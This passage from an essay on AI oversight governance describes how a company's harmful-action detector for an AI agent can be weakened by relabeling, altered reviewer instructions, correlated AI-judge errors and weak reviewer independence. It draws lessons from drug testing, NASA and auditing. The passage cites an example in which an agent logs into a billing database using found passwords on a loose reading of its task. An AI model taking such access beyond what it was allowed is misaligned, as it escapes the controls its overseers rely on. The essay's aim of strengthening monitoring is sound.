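The analyst and a supervisor start by checking the data, the instruments and, if possible, the original test solutions. They may set the failing result aside only if they can document an event during the test that could reasonably have caused it, such as a spilled solution. If they find no clear error, the company's quality unit, which also decides whether to release the batch, takes over the investigation. Passing retests can't replace an unexplained failing result. The quality unit has to consider all of the results together.

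The quality unit can still release such a batch. In the FDA's example, a first result of 89.5% is just below the 90% limit, and seven retests fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The investigation finds no laboratory error, the production records show no problems, and the other tests agree with the retests. The unit could reasonably conclude that the first result was wrong. But it may not pass a batch by averaging the results. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90 but tend to confirm the failure, while results of 80, 85 and 105, which have the same average, suggest that the test itself is unreliable.

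Most of these rules have a close equivalent for labels:

| Drug laboratory | Label review |
|---|---|
| Investigate before retesting. | Look for the permission, or for a fault in the record, before asking anyone for another label. |
| Set a failing result aside only for a documented event that could have caused it. | Remove a harmful label only for a documented fact, such as a permission saved before the run. |
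| Fix the number of retests in advance. | Stop at three readings, even if the shipping team dislikes the answer. |
| Have a second analyst, at least as experienced, do the retest. | Give a disputed run to equally qualified reviewers who have not labeled it before. |
| Take a new sample only if the old one was unrepresentative. | Replace the disputed runs with others only if the clerk can show that the selection was faulty. |
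| Don't let an average hide a failing result. | Judge each run separately, even if most runs like it are harmless. |
| Keep and report every result. | Keep every label, with its date, reviewer and reason. |
| Let the quality unit decide on release. | Let the detector owner and the validator decide whether the new labels go into training. |
| Extend a confirmed failure to related batches. | After confirming a labeling error, check similar runs, including those the detector passed. |

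Change B would fail under the second rule, because "the agent often does this" is not an event in any particular run. It would also fail under the sixth, since its supporters relied on 93% of the relabeled runs being harmless.

The FDA also expects companies to ask whether frequent laboratory errors come from poor training, equipment problems or careless work. Likewise, if later reviewers keep finding that content was wrongly labeled harmful, the company should find out why its first reviewers are so often wrong, or whether the later reviewers have become too lenient.

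The comparison with drug testing has limits. A pill contains a certain amount of codeine regardless of what analysts think, so careful retests should converge on that amount, but more readings of the billing run may converge only on what reviewers believe the definition means. The drug rules also deliberately treat failing and passing results differently. They require an investigation of failing results, while a bad batch that passes by mistake may never be re-examined, although the FDA urges caution with results that barely pass. This suits medicines, where the main danger is releasing a bad batch, but a label review has to question both kinds of result.

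The rules forbid companies from retesting until they get a pass, but they have not ended the practice, which the FDA calls "testing into compliance". In its 2022 guidance, almost 30 years after the Barr ruling, the agency still reports that its inspectors have caught companies doing it.

### Do blinded reviewers give different answers?

Blinding is extra work for the company, so it matters whether people who know the stakes label differently. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 randomized trials in which assessors who knew each patient's treatment and assessors who didn't judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Both groups assessed all or nearly all of the 4,391 patients, so differences between patients can't explain much of any gap between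 the two groups' judgments.

The unblinded assessors made the treatment look better in 15 of the 21 trials. The odds ratio is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it. On average, unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 36% lower than those of blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%). If blinded assessors' ratings gave an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors' ratings would give about 0.51.

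Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and changing the assessments of about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than blinded assessors in both groups, with 35% fewer among treated patients and 18% fewer among controls. A shipping team's reviewers could similarly agree with everyone else about most runs and still shift the boundary through their labels on a small number of found-password logins.

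The results varied a lot, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using the average to correct any single trial. Most of the outcomes also required considerable judgment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no average effect in studies that mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as death. Labels like "authorized" are clearly at the subjective end.

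A second large review seems to conflict with the first. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* in 2016, with Hróbjartsson as a co-author. The review covered 47 trials with 275,078 patients and compared local assessors with central expert committees judging the same subjective events. The average ratio between the local and central odds ratios was 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.04, so the committees made no difference overall.

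Most of the gap probably comes from what the reviews compared. In 35 of Cochrane's 47 trials, the local assessors were already blinded, so the committee had no bias from knowing the treatments to remove. In two trials, the local assessors knew the treatments and the committee judged events it hadn't received from them. The ratio was 0.76, in line with the 2012 result, though two trials are too few to be sure. In the other ten, unblinded local assessors chose which events the committee saw. The ratio was 1.11, with no sign that the committee had corrected any exaggeration. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had left out trials like these ten because such committees often know the earlier answer or see only reported events.

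A single trial supports the same explanation. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* reanalyzed a stroke-prevention trial with 4,881 patients and found that independent review had barely changed the results. The trial had kept its local investigators blinded and trained them well.

*Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* describes another stroke trial, in which local and central assessors disagreed about 25.8% of patients but reached similar conclusions about the treatments. The bias in the 2012 review came from only about 3% of patients. Errors do much more damage when they all favor one answer. However, the stroke trial is weak evidence that random errors are harmless, because its treatments showed little effect by either measure, which left little for random errors to shrink.

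For the invented company, this means blinding the first reviewers and having someone neutral choose the runs. Adding a committee of senior experts to reread whatever the shipping team sends would copy the arrangement in those ten trials, even if it looked rigorous.

### What reviewers still need to know

Reviewers may complain that the clerk has removed context they need. They would be right if the file lacked the insurer's permission settings, which can decide the case. Kahan and colleagues discuss the same problem in trials for bowel disease, where a local doctor knows the patient's symptoms and history but a central expert sees only a video of the colon.

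They advise using whichever kind of assessor makes fewer mistakes, or combining one local assessor with two central ones if nobody knows which kind that is. Suppose a local assessor who knows how insurers set up their databases wrongly condemns 5% of harmless runs, and two central assessors without that knowledge each condemn 10%. If their errors are independent, the majority wrongly condemns 1.9% of harmless runs, compared with 5% for the local assessor alone and 2.8% for a majority of three central ones. The two central assessors can also outvote the local one if that person turns out to be biased.

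But Kahan and colleagues assume that even the local doctor doesn't know which treatment the patient received. The clerk can usually separate background knowledge from knowledge of the stakes. For example, the clerk includes the permission settings in the file but leaves out the size of the customer's contract. A reviewer who needs another fact asks the clerk in writing, and the clerk sends the answer to everyone reading that run.

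Some facts that reviewers need to judge a run can also reveal what the blinding is meant to hide. An unusual permission might identify the company's largest customer, and a reviewer may recognize the latest release by the way the agent writes its commands. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which the blinding had clearly failed, for instance because an X-ray showed the ceramic material used in the new treatment. The company can check its blinding by occasionally asking reviewers to guess which runs the detector flagged. If they do much better than chance, either the files reveal too much or it is simply obvious which runs a detector would flag. The clerk can find out which by asking the reviewers how they guessed.

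### AI models as reviewers

With a million runs a month, the company will want AI models to do much of the labeling. A model is easy to blind because it has access only to the file it receives, and it has no financial stake in the release. The main worry is that it may make the same mistakes as the policy.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made very similar errors even when they shared neither.

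A model's preference for its own work is partly justified. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using math, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Stronger models favored their own answers more, largely because those answers were better. But when stronger models were wrong, they were also more biased toward their own answers than weaker models were. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this bias.

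A reviewer built from the same model as the policy isn't an independent check on the policy's judgment. Suppose the agent logged in to the billing database because it took "find out why the report fails" as permission. A copy of the same model with a reviewer's instructions may well read the request the same way. Asking the reviewer ten times, as OpenAI does with its image grader, evens out random variation but doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

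A model from another developer is a better choice, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it won't be fully independent either. Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so the company should use seeded runs to measure the overlap for its own models. If two models each wrongly clear 10 of 100 harmful seeds, they would share about one mistake if their errors were independent. If they share eight, the second model adds very little. Some of the seeds should be harmful runs by the company's own agent, since a related model is most likely to wrongly clear those.

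Human reviewers should still settle disputes and read a random sample of runs where the models agree. If people read only the disagreements, they will miss the mistakes the models share.

### Changes to the instructions

Blinding and independent reading don't help if someone changes the instructions that every reviewer follows. Suppose the company adds the sentence "A password stored in the customer's project is available to the agent." Honest reviewers will then call logins with found passwords harmless, and the company will have made change B without disputing a single label. If the reviewers are AIs, the company can relabel its whole archive overnight. NASA made a similar change when it began treating foam strikes on the space shuttle as a maintenance matter.

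The company can use the reference set to check whether a new sentence in the labeling instructions narrows what counts as harmful, provided it keeps the old labels. Kappa won't reveal the change, and may even rise, because the new sentence is clearer than the old rule. Seeded runs won't reveal it either if someone updates their answers to match the new sentence. Before adopting the sentence, the company randomly gives half its reviewers the old instructions and half the new ones, and both groups label the 500 harmful runs in the set. Suppose the first group calls 480 of them harmful and the second only 384. Both groups make ordinary mistakes, so the difference of 96 shows the effect of the edit. The company can then read those runs and decide whether it wants to call them harmless.

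If the definition changes, a second set of labels is added under the new definition and the first set is kept. Later detectors are scored against both sets, so nobody can mistake the effect of a looser definition for an improvement in the detector.

### Keeping the reference set useful

A reference set goes out of date as the agent changes and customers start storing permissions in new places. People also get to know its cases. An engineer who has seen a detector fail on a particular run will be tempted to add very similar training examples, which will raise the detector's score on the reference set more than they improve its performance on other runs.

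The company therefore adds 100 harmful runs a year, along with some harmless ones. It draws them from random samples, past incidents and disagreement sets, and settles each label with the full blind procedure. The shipping team can suggest runs but doesn't choose them. The company reports results for the old and new parts separately, because a combined figure can hide poor performance on the agent's latest behavior. If the detector catches 90% of the original 500 harmful runs but only 60% of the 100 new ones, the combined figure is still 85%.

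Removing runs is riskier than adding them, because the easiest way to raise the score is to remove the runs the detector gets wrong. The company removes a run only for a written reason unrelated to any detector's answer, and keeps reporting the score with that run included for another year. If a settled label turns out to be wrong, the company corrects it and rescores earlier detectors too, so comparisons stay fair. It also seals part of the set and uses that part only once a year. If the detector scores much better on the open part than on the sealed part, people have probably been tuning it to the cases they know.

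The reviewers need regular checks as well. Drug laboratories periodically test reference solutions of known strength, and if an instrument gives the wrong reading, the FDA tells them not to use any data from the suspect period. The invented company checks its reviewers in the same way, using seeded runs. When a reviewer, human or AI, starts to get seeded runs wrong, the company withdraws every label that reviewer has given since the last batch they passed and has someone else reread those runs.

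## Reporting lines and the authority to refuse

A detector owner's authority depends on who sets its budget, who rates its staff and who can overrule it. A vice president who controls the budget can undo the invented company's blind reviews by cutting the number of reviewers. A vice president who writes the owner's performance rating may not have to do anything, because the owner can guess how a refusal would affect the rating. Organizations that build spacecraft, reactors and drugs face the same questions about their own checkers, and some of their arrangements have failed badly.

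### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes a standard, number 1012, for checking that a product meets its specification and does what its users need. The edition now in force, from IEEE (2024), covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. In the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) divided a checker's independence into three parts:

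- Technical independence means that the checkers did not develop the product. They form their own understanding of the problem, and they use their own tools or test any that they share with the developers.
- Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a separate organization. They choose what to test, how and when, and they send findings to developers and managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval.
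- Financial independence means that somebody outside the development organization controls the checkers' budget, so that nobody can divert the money when a project runs late.

IEEE describes five common arrangements, which differ in how much of each kind of independence they preserve. The last column shows what each arrangement would mean for the invented company.

| Form | Technical | Managerial | Financial | The detector owner would be |
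|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous | a separate organization |
| Modified | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous | a team with its own staff and budget that reports to the head of product |
| Integrated | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous | a team that works beside the shipping team but has its own managers and money |
| Internal | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | a second team inside the product division |
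| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | a few members of the shipping team |

There is some reason to doubt that the modified form is financially independent. IEEE rates it that way because the checkers have a separate budget. But in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a committee advising NASA pointed out that these checkers take both direction and funding from the organization that manages development. The committee's view seems closer to how budgets work, since a head of product who gives the detector owner $5 million this year can give it $3 million next year. TD Bank's anti-money-laundering staff also had their own budget, and executives expected it to stay flat.

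### Reactors and drugs

US nuclear rules focus on whom safety checkers report to. Appendix B, in force since 1970, requires power plants to have staff who check safety-related work. These staff must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. They must also have direct access to the managers who can act on their findings. Companies may otherwise choose their own organizational structure.

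This would bar the detector owner from reporting to anyone whose bonus depends on the release date. It wouldn't clearly let the owner halt a release, because the rule describes authority to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that they were carried out.

In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B that would adjust quality checks to the safety significance of each part and could remove some oversight of suppliers. Companies that don't choose Appendix T would stay under Appendix B. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the Commission's chairman wanted the final version ready for review around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

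Drug rules are more direct about the authority to refuse. The eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives a drug maker's quality unit the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished products, including products that another company makes under contract. The unit also approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The rule requires that the unit's duties be in writing and that it have adequate laboratories.

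A detector owner with the same authority could reject a new detector, labels bought from an outside vendor, or the sentence in the labeling instructions that would introduce change B indirectly. This is probably the best model for the invented company because it gives the checker authority over a particular decision instead of relying on the checker's general standing.

But putting a power in writing doesn't guarantee that a company will respect it. One of the most common entries in the FDA's yearly lists of problems its inspectors find at drug plants is a quality unit whose duties the company hadn't written down or didn't fully follow. Inspectors can easily cite this fault, so the lists can't show how often managers pressure the unit to release a bad batch.

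### The three lines model

Many large companies organize their checks using the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last substantially revised in 2020. First-line managers make and sell the product and manage the risks that come with it. Second-line specialists, such as compliance officers, help, monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of both and answers to the board instead of management.

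The shipping team belongs in the first line. The detector owner is harder to place, because it runs a safeguard every day, which is first-line work, and also judges the shipping team's risks, which is second-line work. Under the model, a company can combine first- and second-line roles. Internal audit shouldn't own the detector, since it would then be auditing its own decisions, but it can check whether every boundary change had the right signatures.

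The model protects the second line less than its name suggests, because second-line staff are still part of management and the chief executive can cut their budget or overrule them. The compliance departments at U.S. Bank and TD were both second lines.

| Arrangement | Who sets the budget | Who rates the staff | Who can overrule a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE's integrated form | An organization separate from development | Managers outside development | Senior managers, who must receive the findings unedited |
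| Nuclear quality staff | The company | Managers sufficiently free of cost and schedule | Left to the company |
| Drug quality unit | The company, which must provide adequate laboratories | Left to the company | The rule provides no appeal |
| Second line | Management | Management | The chief executive |
| Third line | The board approves it | The board oversees the head of audit | Nobody may change a finding, though managers may decline to act on it |

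### What happens to internal auditors

Internal audit has the best protection in that table, so it is a good test of what a reporting line can do. In *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), published by the Institute's research foundation, Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed 494 heads of internal audit in North America. Of these, 55% said someone had directed them to omit or modify an important finding at least once, and 17% said this had happened at least three times.

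Interference with the choice of work was almost as common. About 49% had been told not to audit a high-risk area, and 32% had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody. For a detector owner, the equivalents would be an order to skip the disagreement set for a big customer's agent, or to look for faults in a rival team's agent.

A larger survey by the Institute in the same year covered more than 14,000 auditors in 166 countries. A smaller share, roughly a quarter, reported pressure to suppress or substantially change a valid finding. That survey included many junior auditors, who are less likely to deal with executives.

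These figures cover whole careers, auditors may have refused the instructions they received, and some of the disputed findings may have been wrong. Still, the 55% comes from people who usually have a direct line to the board, so a detector owner who reports to a vice president should expect at least as much pressure. Executives made these requests despite that line, but it gives the auditor somewhere to take them.

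### NASA and the foam

Few organizations have had more checkers than NASA's space shuttle program. About 82 seconds after the shuttle *Columbia* launched on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit its left wing. The damage let in hot gas during re-entry on February 1, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) traced how NASA had come to accept such strikes. The original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed anything that could damage the shuttle. On the first flight, in 1981, debris caused so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. The Board found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. As shuttles kept returning safely, managers began to treat the strikes as a maintenance matter that affected repair time between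 flights. They called the strikes "in-family", meaning a problem that NASA had seen, analyzed and understood before.

Change B relies on the same argument. NASA could infer little about large pieces of foam from its experience with small ones, just as the invented company can infer little about the next login from a thousand harmless ones.

In October 2002, foam broke off *Atlantis*'s fuel tank and dented a ring on one of its booster rockets. The foam came from the same part of the tank as the piece that later fatally damaged *Columbia*. NASA had classified earlier known losses from that spot as "in-flight anomalies", which engineers normally had to resolve before the next launch. This time managers assigned a study instead, due after the next flight, and later postponed the deadline until after *Columbia*'s flight. Classifying the loss as an anomaly might have delayed the launches, and NASA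 was trying to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004. The Board concluded that this schedule had influenced the decision.

The safety staff had lacked the independence to object. Ten years earlier, the National Research Council had noted that the safety office at Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the shuttle program because it reported to the center's director. But the program provided part of the office's money for checking software. The Board found that safety staff still depended on the program for resources in 2003 and were largely silent in the meetings where managers discussed the foam strike during *Columbia*'s last flight.

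To fix this, the Board proposed an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would be able to grant waivers from technical requirements. It would also decide what counted as an anomalous event, which corresponds to taking control of the labels away from the team that ships the AI policy.

NASA built something weaker than the Board proposed. It first set up an authority under its chief engineer, who gave named experts the power to rule on particular technical subjects. In 2006, under new administrator Michael Griffin, NASA replaced this with a system in which authority passes through the directors of its research and flight centers. Engineers with technical authority have funding from outside the projects they oversee, and they can take a disagreement up the chain to the administrator. But the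 project's manager may go ahead at the project's risk while the dispute is open. So the separate body the Board proposed, with sole power over waivers, no longer exists and may never have fully existed.

In June 2006, under the new arrangement, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded "no-go" for the launch of *Discovery* because of the risk from foam on another part of the tank. Griffin overruled them. Neither appealed, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* launched on July 4 and returned safely.

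The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, just as earlier safe returns hadn't proved that foam was harmless. But two senior people had refused in writing, Griffin had to overrule them in his own name, and all three knew the fallback. The decision to treat foam as "in-family" had built up over 20 years, so nobody had to take responsibility for it by name in the same way.

### Who decides at AI companies

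METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The paper lists some form of accountability in all twelve, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. These frameworks mostly concern whether a model is safe enough to build or release.

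The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns the review of evidence to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders. The group approves the company's threat models, which describe how a model could cause severe harm. As a second line without a veto, it only makes recommendations on releases, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A safety committee of the board can reverse that decision and is the only body that can overrule the chief executive.

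The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires internal governance bodies to judge the safety argument adequate before a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability goes on general release. It doesn't give any one person a right to refuse.

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who also helps lead the research that produces the models. That research role makes him an unlikely choice for a job that, by the nuclear test, should be independent of schedule.

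Since February, Anthropic has relied more on its published Risk Reports, which give its decisions on whether to keep developing and deploying its models. It shares them with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect board members. The trustees may also ask for an outside review of a report. They had not done so for the August 2026 report, and Mowshowitz thought they should at least do it next time. Anthropic also reviewed the risks of its most capable internal model before using it widely inside the company. Mowshowitz welcomed this but noted that the review was short and consisted mostly of discussions among key people.

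The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about roles. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to allocate four responsibilities for severe risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and giving assurance that the work is adequate. The last three correspond closely to the three lines. The code suggests assigning support and monitoring to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not in charge of research or product development. Signatories also agree to provide enough staff, money, computing power and information for each role.

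METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, has a section on risk responsibility with headings for defined duties, resources and a healthy risk culture. A company could fill in that section without specifying who writes a detector's labels.

None of these documents appears to name an owner for detector labels. Anthropic says it regularly updates its classifiers based on how people use its models, but it doesn't name anyone who must approve changes to what they flag. This may only mean that companies keep such details in internal documents. But the public frameworks apply mainly when a company releases a new model, and a detector can change many times between releases. If a retrained detector misses harm that the old one caught, the safeguard that the safety committee approved may no longer be in place.

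### Protection for those who refuse

A detector owner who can lose their job for refusing has limited authority, whatever their place in the org chart. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that train the most powerful models if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Many detector owners would fit that description.

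These employees may report, without punishment, a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and keep the person who reports a problem informed.

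The act protects people who report, but not necessarily people who refuse. Suppose the detector owner declines to sign change B and gets a poor rating. Letting through 400 more unauthorized logins a month is bad but nowhere near catastrophic by this definition. An older California law protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, but relabeling these runs may not be illegal.

A company could close part of this gap itself by promising in its published safety framework that no boundary change will take effect without the detector owner's signature. The act, as quoted in METR's comparison, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" such a framework, so overriding the owner would breach the act, and the owner could report it. But companies may keep their promises vague to avoid this.

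OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. On October 9, 2026, the company announced it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press (October 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

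The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about sensitive information, a researcher can break it while doing safety work, and colleagues can conclude that it is safer to say less. Outside evaluators also aren't on Senate Bill 53's list of people staff may report to. So employees who deal with evaluators need written rules on what they may share, and someone other than their managers should decide whether they broke those rules.

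Boards usually have to approve the removal of a head of internal audit. The invented company gives its detector owner the same protection and extends it to any pay cut or transfer within a year of the owner refusing a change. The board can still dismiss an owner who leaks customer data or does poor work, but it must hear the owner's side first.

### The objection from product knowledge

The shipping team has two good arguments against this separation. The first is that distant checkers work more slowly and know less about the system. The US Air Force told the National Research Council that independent checkers found errors that would otherwise have been missed, but that the further the checkers were from the developers, the longer their findings took to arrive. Checkers inside the developer's company already know the system, which saves time and money.

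A separate safety team can also give everyone else an excuse not to think about safety. Mowshowitz reports that Elon Musk said his AI company, xAI, had no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. Mowshowitz found this absurd, but agreed that the people who build the models must also see safety as largely their job.

The second argument is that a detector owner has an incentive to flag too many runs, because the owner is blamed for misses but gets little credit for letting harmless runs pass. Suppose the company considers one miss as bad as 20 false positives. It should then flag any run with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being harmful (about 4.8%). If the owner feels the full consequences of a miss but only a tenth of those of a false positive, the owner will want to flag any run above 1 in 201 (about 0.5%). This can happen without dishonesty, since complaints about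 false positives go to customer support while the owner's colleagues remember last year's incident.

An owner with too much protection could therefore do real damage. Customers would switch the detector off or learn to ignore it, just as the users who approved 97% of their coding agent's permission prompts had learned to ignore those prompts. The invented company responds in three ways.

### A false positive budget

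The first is a limit on the share of harmless runs that the detector may flag. The company also sets a minimum recall, because the detector's owner could otherwise stay within the limit by letting the detector miss more harmful runs.

Suppose the detector may wrongly flag at most 0.75% of harmless runs and must have a recall of at least 88%. At the start, it wrongly flags 9,980 of 998,000 harmless runs, or 1%, which is about 2,500 over the limit. This gives the detector's owner a reason to look for a fix instead of waiting for the shipping team to complain.

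| | False positives | Share of harmless runs | Recall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9,980 | 1.00% | 90% | Over budget |
| Change A | 4,090 | 0.41% | 90% | Meets both limits |
| Change B | 4,490 | 0.45% | 70% | Recall too low |

Either limit alone would have been a poor guide, because change B stays within the budget as easily as change A does, and the original detector has enough recall.

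The budget must count only harmless runs that are wrongly flagged, so that catching more harmful runs doesn't use it up. If the company instead capped all flags at the original 11,780, a rise in harmful runs would force the owner to let some through. For example, if harmful runs doubled to 4,000, the same detector would catch 3,600 of them and wrongly flag 9,960 harmless runs, so the owner would have to drop 1,780 flags. Meta's limit on lost revenue had this fault.

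Google's engineers have used a similar tool, an error budget, to settle arguments between people who want to release new features and people who keep services running. If a service is allowed to be unavailable 0.1% of the time, new releases can continue until failures have used up that allowance. Both sides agree on the limit in advance, and a monitoring system measures the failures.

The detector's false positives are harder to measure than downtime because someone must decide which flags were wrong. The shipping team could use up the budget by disputing every flag, and the detector's owner could stay within it by calling every doubtful run harmful. So each month the company has blinded reviewers read 400 random flags to estimate the number of false positives. If 85% of flags are false, the estimate would be accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points, or roughly 400 of the month's flags.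 Reading each sampled run once takes about 33 hours in total, at five minutes a run.

The shipping team shouldn't set the limits by itself, because the budget would then become another cap. In the invented company, the chief risk officer proposes both limits once a year after hearing from both teams, and a board committee approves them. If no available detector can meet both limits, the committee has to decide which one to relax. It can also pay for better labels or delay the release.

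### Embedded engineers without label authority

The detector owner places two of its engineers with the shipping team to stay informed about the product. They attend the team's meetings, read complaints and learn how customers set up their systems. They can explain a run to reviewers in writing and draft a request for a boundary change, but they can't label a disputed run or sign a change. The detector owner rates their work and pays them.

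This resembles IEEE's integrated form, which gives up some technical independence for speed but keeps management and funding separate from the development group's. In the embedded form, by contrast, the development group controls the checkers' assignments. The National Research Council warned that embedded checkers face peer pressure and risk "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions". The invented company's engineers will feel some of that pressure because they eat lunch with the people whose release they might delay. The company moves them back after a year, and their lack of a vote limits the pressure's effect.

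The drawback is that the people who know most about a run don't make the decisions about it. If the embedded engineers often turn out to be right when the reviewers are wrong, the written file is probably missing something the engineers know, and the clerk should add it for everyone.

### A recorded right of appeal

The shipping team can also appeal a refusal to the chief risk officer, who is not responsible for any release. An appeal must concern a kind of run, not a named customer. Facebook's Public Policy staff could ask for leniency toward a particular publisher, and the invented company doesn't want its largest customers to get similar leniency.

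The officer may uphold the refusal, ask for more evidence or overrule the detector owner. To overrule, the officer signs a note with the reason, an expiry date and the best estimate of the harm. For change B, the estimate would read, "About 400 harmful runs a month that the detector used to catch will now pass." Many executives would hesitate to sign that sentence, even if they would approve the same change described as "a reduction in false positives".

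A detector owner who is overruled can appeal too, to the board committee. While the appeal is open, the shipping team, unlike a NASA project manager, can go ahead only if the old detector keeps blocking the disputed runs. This could delay a good change for several weeks, so the committee has ten working days to answer.

Every quarter the committee reads all the refusals, appeals and overrulings. If the officer has overruled the owner in 25 of 30 cases, either the owner keeps refusing good changes or the officer isn't letting the owner do the job. The committee can find out which by having blinded reviewers read a sample of the runs that now pass. It should look almost as closely if the owner has won all 30 cases, or if there were no refusals.

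## Who chooses and pays the checker

Whoever hires the blinded reviewers can decide not to hire them again. Suppose the invented company sends its disputed runs to an outside labeling firm, and the shipping team manages the contract because it needs the most labels. The reviewers don't know which answer would lower the flag rate, but their employer does, because the shipping team complains whenever too many disputed runs are labeled harmful. The firm can respond without asking anyone to lie, for example by moving its strictest reviewers to another client or training reviewers to give customers the benefit of the doubt.

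The pressure mostly affects doubtful cases. Suppose the firm labels 1,000 runs a month, and 50 of them could reasonably be labeled either harmful or harmless. If its reviewers used to call half of these harmful and now call them all harmless, 25 labels change. The company can't detect this with the seeded runs, because it chose them for having clear answers. An employee who hopes to be promoted into the shipping team has a similar reason to favor that team in doubtful cases.

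### Biased judgments that people believe

The labeling firm's managers may sincerely think they have become more accurate. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process "moral seduction". The theory is meant to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

In the first of three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 auditors from a large US accounting firm read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. They approved the company's accounting 29% of the time when they worked for the company and 21% when they worked for the investor. Reading who had hired them was enough to produce this gap, even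 though neither client could actually pay or dismiss them. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The second experiment put 112 people into groups of four to negotiate the sale of a fictional company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each. After advising their side, the agents gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, and earned $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents still put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's figure.

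Some agents received a flat fee, some received a share of the result, and some could hope for more work from their client. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates. In the third experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. Sellers' agents again gave higher estimates than buyers' agents, even when they had never met the client. Agents also overestimated their own accuracy, as 57% bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25% of all agents were that close.

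The finding about pay is weaker than the finding about taking sides. Each of the last two experiments had only 56 agents across six conditions, so a moderate effect of pay could easily have gone unnoticed. Three dollars is also a small reward for accuracy. But the agents' private estimates differed by millions depending on whom they had just advised. The invented company therefore bars any engineer who has argued for a boundary change from labeling runs that bear on it, even if the engineer has a fixed salary and means to be fair.

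### The Gujarat experiment

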